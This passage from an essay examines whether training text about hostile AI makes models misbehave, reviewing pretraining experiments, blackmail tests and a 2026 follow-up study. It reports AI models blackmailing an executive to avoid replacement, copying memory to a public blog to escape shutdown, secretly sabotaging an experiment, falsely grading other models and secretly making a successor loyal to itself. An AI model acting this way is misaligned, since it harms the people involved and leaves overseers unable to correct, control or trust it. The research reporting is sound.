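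The researchers tested them on 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma for an AI assistant and offering one good choice and one bad one. In a question based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the assistant is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own. The researchers wrote extra training documents about scenarios like those in the main questions, but none for a second set of questions, to see whether any effect carried over. The table shows how often each model made the bad choice before post-training.

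| Pretraining text | Main questions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 31% supports Turner's view, because it came from removing text that was already on the web. However, the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI as well as text about villains like HAL. Tice and colleagues didn't remove fiction alone, so their result doesn't show how much of the harm, if any, comes from stories.

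Adding text about badly behaved AI had surprisingly little effect. The model given this text made the bad choice about half the time, as it would have by choosing at random. On the second set of questions, the extra text made no difference. After identical post-training, the model trained on the extra text behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen many examples of it. If so, stories about Skynet might even be useful training text, provided developers train the model well afterwards.

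Training on documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, and much of it lasted. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Stories about well-behaved AI worked much less well than these documents. One set consisted of old novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues suspect that too much of the fiction is scenery and plot, and that a small model cannot apply a fictional companion's behavior to a decision about its own successor. Their other documents also resembled the test much more closely. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they illustrated its constitution, or because its models were more capable, but nobody has tested both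 groups' stories on the same model.

This is a careful experiment, but the models were far smaller than Claude and answered multiple-choice questions instead of taking actions. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the pretraining with different random starting points, so they do not know how much the results vary by chance.

### Reasoning without a story

According to the theory of instrumental convergence, an AI with a task has a reason to avoid replacement whether or not it has learned from stories about hostile AI. Much of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. One model wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". Claude Opus 4 leaked secrets under each of eight assigned goals, though the rate ranged from 2% to 84%. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 80% of runs when it had a goal to protect,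 but almost never when it faced replacement without such a goal.

Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain this way. It used blackmail in 86% of runs when it had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities, so the company's work didn't depend on its survival. Some models wrote things like "Self-preservation is critical", which could be a line from a film. Others distrusted what Johnson said about the replacement, or reasoned that because they had served the company well, shutting them down must be bad for it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

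Another result seems to count against the idea that Claude was acting out a drama. In one version, Claude Opus 4 had instructions to consider first whether it was in a test or a real workplace. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test. If it had been knowingly playing a villain, it would have had little reason to hold back in a test. But a model can imitate a fictional character without identifying the situation as fiction, and its stated beliefs may not have determined its behaviour.

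Both explanations could be partly right. A model has to learn somewhere that knowing about an executive's affair gives it leverage, and it could learn that from thrillers about people. It could also learn from *2001* that an AI puts its mission first, and then infer on its own what the mission requires.

Researchers could separate the explanations by pretraining three versions of a capable model. The first would be trained on a full dataset, the second on the same data without fiction about hostile AI, and the third on the same data without an equal amount of other fiction. Researchers would then give all three the same post-training and run the blackmail test on each, with and without an assigned goal. If stories about hostile AI matter, the second version should misbehave less than the other two. If the misbehavior comes only from reasoning about the goal, all three should misbehave about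 equally when they have one and hardly at all when they don't.

This would take a lot of computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, and a model like Claude would take far more. A test that needs less computing would tell an existing model that Alex is a human assistant whom Johnson plans to dismiss. If the model chose blackmail as often as when Alex is an AI, the blackmail would not depend on any special beliefs about AI. A large drop would suggest that the model's beliefs about how AI behaves matter, though post-training that treated human and AI characters differently might also explain it.

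### Newer failures

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., July 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail tests, notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original problem. Some of that progress may depend on models recognising that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed signs of this recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

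Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces, and several of their examples bear little resemblance to Skynet. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs of a scenario in which it thought the experiment would wrong another AI. Claude models falsely graded other models' behaviour to protect refusals they thought were right. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of cases when an honest grade would have helped train the refusals away, but in only 16.7% when the researchers reversed the consequence. Claude Opus 4.5 helped a nervous employee alert people outside the company to a misleading safety claim.

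These models behave more like the hero of a whistleblower film than like a machine that hates people. But the old pattern still appeared in another simulation, where Gemini had instructions to accept being shut down but copied its memory to a public blog, reasoning, "I can’t risk being deleted." Lynch and colleagues do not discuss whether science fiction influenced any of this behavior.

### Filters, better stories and warnings

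If text about hostile AI does make models behave worse, developers could remove it or add examples of AI behaving well. On Tice and colleagues' main questions, removing the text lowered the rate of bad choices to 31%, adding good examples lowered it to 9%, and doing both lowered it to about 4%. Adding examples is also easier, because the researchers got most of the benefit by adding them near the end of pretraining, so a company would not have to restart pretraining.

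A thorough filter would remove information a model may need. A model that had never read about deceptive AI would be of little use for checking whether another model was deceiving people. The filter would also have to remove a growing amount of news, since accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe rule-breaking by AI agents in far more detail than *Delete* does. Tice and colleagues see a better case for removing specific material, such as explanations of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

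People are already writing better stories. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of them for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments. But it is hard to decide what a good AI should do in them. Heroes in fiction often disobey bad orders, and developers might not want a model to do the same, as the whistleblowing Claude shows. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether their stories worked because they portrayed psychological skills, or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked as well.

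Writers could also stop publishing stories and warnings about dangerous AI. In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, one reader feared that people would use Turner's argument as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculates about evil AI. Another commenter doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of tokens. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, which is only about one part in 77 million of a 10-trillion-token training set. A famous film has a larger share because thousands of people write reviews, jokes and arguments about it, which its director can't withdraw.

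Asking people to keep quiet would therefore deprive the public of real warnings and probably do little to improve the models' behavior. Companies choose their models' training data, so they can deal with the problem without limiting what anyone else may publish. One commenter suggested that websites discussing misalignment should try to block the programs that collect training text, which would still let people read the warnings, but admitted that no method is foolproof. The most effective documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment also contain warnings of a kind, since many describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it.
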